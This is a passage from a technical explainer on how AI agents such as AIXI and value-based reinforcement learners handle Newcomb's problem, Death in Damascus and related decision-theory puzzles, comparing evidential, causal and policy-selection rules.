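- **Condition on the next action:** Σₛ μ(s | h, a) μ(e | s, h, a)
- **Condition on the whole policy:** Σₛ μ(s | h, π) μ(e | s, h, π)
- **Intervene:** Σₛ μ(s | h) μ(e | s, h, a)

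In the policy version, the agent treats the fact that all its remaining actions will agree with π as evidence. The causal rule has no separate policy version, because future interventions provide no evidence about the next percept. All three rules use the agent's past actions as evidence.

The three differ on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the box is initially as likely to be full as empty. Choosing to look is not itself evidence about the contents.

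| Plan | Condition on next action | Condition on whole policy | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Don't look, take both | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Look, then take one box whatever it contains | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Look, then take both whatever it contains | 6 | 2 | 6 |

An agent that conditions only on its next action expects to find the box full half the time. If it conditions on its whole policy, a plan to take one box is evidence that the box is full. But neither evidential agent would carry out that plan after looking in the box, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes gains 1.

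Both evidential agents therefore prefer not to look, but they would pay different amounts to avoid looking. The agent that conditions on its next action would pay up to 3, the difference between 9 and 6. The agent that conditions on its whole policy would pay up to 7, because it expects only 2 if it looks. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and would pay nothing.

### Which rule AIXI follows

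In AIXI's mixture, the weight of each environment, w(ν | h), depends on the history but not on the action AIXI is considering. This is the causal rule if the hidden state is the identity of the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the mixture "explicitly causal". Unlike the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues, AIXI also doesn't treat its past actions as evidence about the environment.

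AIXI might still learn to take one box. One program in its hypothesis class fixes the contents of the box before reading the action, and under that hypothesis AIXI takes both boxes. Another program reads the action first and then gives a reward of 10 for one-boxing 90% of the time. If the problem repeats and the predictor is right about 90% of AIXI's actions, this second program fits the history well. Provided AIXI has tried both actions often enough, it would then take one box because it wrongly believes that doing so fills the box.

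Wyeth and Hutter also study a variant, joint AIXI, that uses the universal prior to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Its weights, w(ν | h, a), depend on the next action. Treating actions as data makes learning harder. Even in an environment that simply repeats each action back as the next percept, the agent's predictions never become reliable for some sequences of actions. Solomonoff's normalization solves this problem for deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the problematic sequences itself.

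An agent that predicts its own actions can also use them as evidence about agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that such an agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, because it expects the copy to do whatever it does. A causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on the copy's.

### Policies a learner can settle on

Many practical reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied how these value-based learners behave when rewards depend on their policy.

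Suppose a learner takes only the first of two boxes with probability p and takes both otherwise. A perfect predictor reads this policy and puts 10 in the first box with probability p, while the second box always holds 1. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 1. A learner that takes one box 90% of the time will estimate these values at 9 and 10, and so start to take both boxes more often. The estimate for taking both is higher by 1 at every p, so the learner continues until it always takes both boxes and earns 1, although a policy of always taking one box would earn 10.

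A policy is ratifiable if, while the agent follows it, no other action would earn more than the ones it takes. Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the learner eventually takes the action that looks best almost all the time. Accurate estimates generally require the learner to keep trying every action. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops exploring early might settle on one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing.

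Ratifiable policies can be good or bad. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids Death. Death has predicted the agent's policy and chosen a city with the same probabilities. In a coordination game, the agent and a copy that uses the same policy each earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise.

| Problem | Best policy | Average reward | Ratifiable policies | Average reward |
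|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | Always take one box | 10 | Always take both | 1 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | Each city half the time | 5 |
| Coordination with a copy | Always a | 2 | Always a | 2 |
| | | | Always b | 1 |
| | | | a one third of the time | 0.67 |

Every problem in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that takes the action it estimates to be better, except when it occasionally explores at random, cannot settle on equal probabilities, so its policy never converges. In experiments on a similar problem, learners whose probabilities changed smoothly with their estimates reliably converged if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which even these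 learners fail to converge.

These results depend on what the predictor can see. If it predicts the action itself with 90% accuracy, even when the agent randomizes, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary MDP, so a value-based learner can learn to take one box. They consider the version where the prediction depends on the policy more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can work out its action probabilities even if it acts almost randomly.

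### Choosing a policy instead of an action

The agent could instead calculate the expected reward of each complete policy, including its effect on the predictor, and follow the best one. This is the policy-selection view. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests it on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

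p(2α − 1) + 1 − α

The expected reward of the policy is therefore

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The expected reward rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is below 0.55. The agent in the experiment compared a range of values of p and always chose the best one, taking one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test also didn't need infradistributions, because a single distribution gives the same answer when the agent knows the accuracy. The experiment shows that choosing among policies works when the agent knows how the predictor responds to them.

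A set of distributions would matter if the agent knew only that the accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always taking one box guarantees an expected reward of 5, and always taking both guarantees 2. Taking one box half the time guarantees 5.5, because the terms in α cancel. An agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward would therefore randomize.

Causal theorists reply, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper did in 1978, that one-boxers get rich only because the predictor rewards irrationality. The box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. If it is full, a two-boxer gets 11 and a one-boxer gets 10; if it is empty, they get 1 and 0. One-boxers do better on average because they face full boxes more often, but each would have gained 1 more by taking both boxes. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured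 taking one.

The reply is convincing about a single choice made after the prediction, but much less convincing about which policy an agent should have. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the opaque box may hold $1,000,000 and the other box holds $1,000. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs because the contract causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. It values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that already follows a one-boxing policy can expect $990,000 without the contract. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) argues that causal decision theory leads to a guaranteed loss in some sequences of choices.

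Policy selection can also require an agent to pass up an available gain. Suppose the agent has adopted a policy of taking one box whatever it sees, then looks and finds that box empty. It must leave the other box and get nothing, although taking it would gain 1. A defender can answer that an agent making an exception for empty boxes has a different policy, to which the predictor may respond differently. The infra-Bayesian update similarly keeps an agent to its plan.

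In the kitten problem, policy selection agrees with causal decision theory that the agent should pet the kitten, because the parasite doesn't respond to the agent's policy. The agent therefore has to know which parts of its environment respond to its policy and which are merely correlated with its actions. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that updateless decision theory, a leading proposal for choosing policies this way, still had no explicit formalization.

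An agent that doesn't know how its environment responds could try to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues note that this would in principle avoid the failures of value-based learners, but that nobody yet knows how practical it is. The maker of the self-driving car, for example, would have to use each driving style it wanted to compare for long enough that other drivers learned what to expect.
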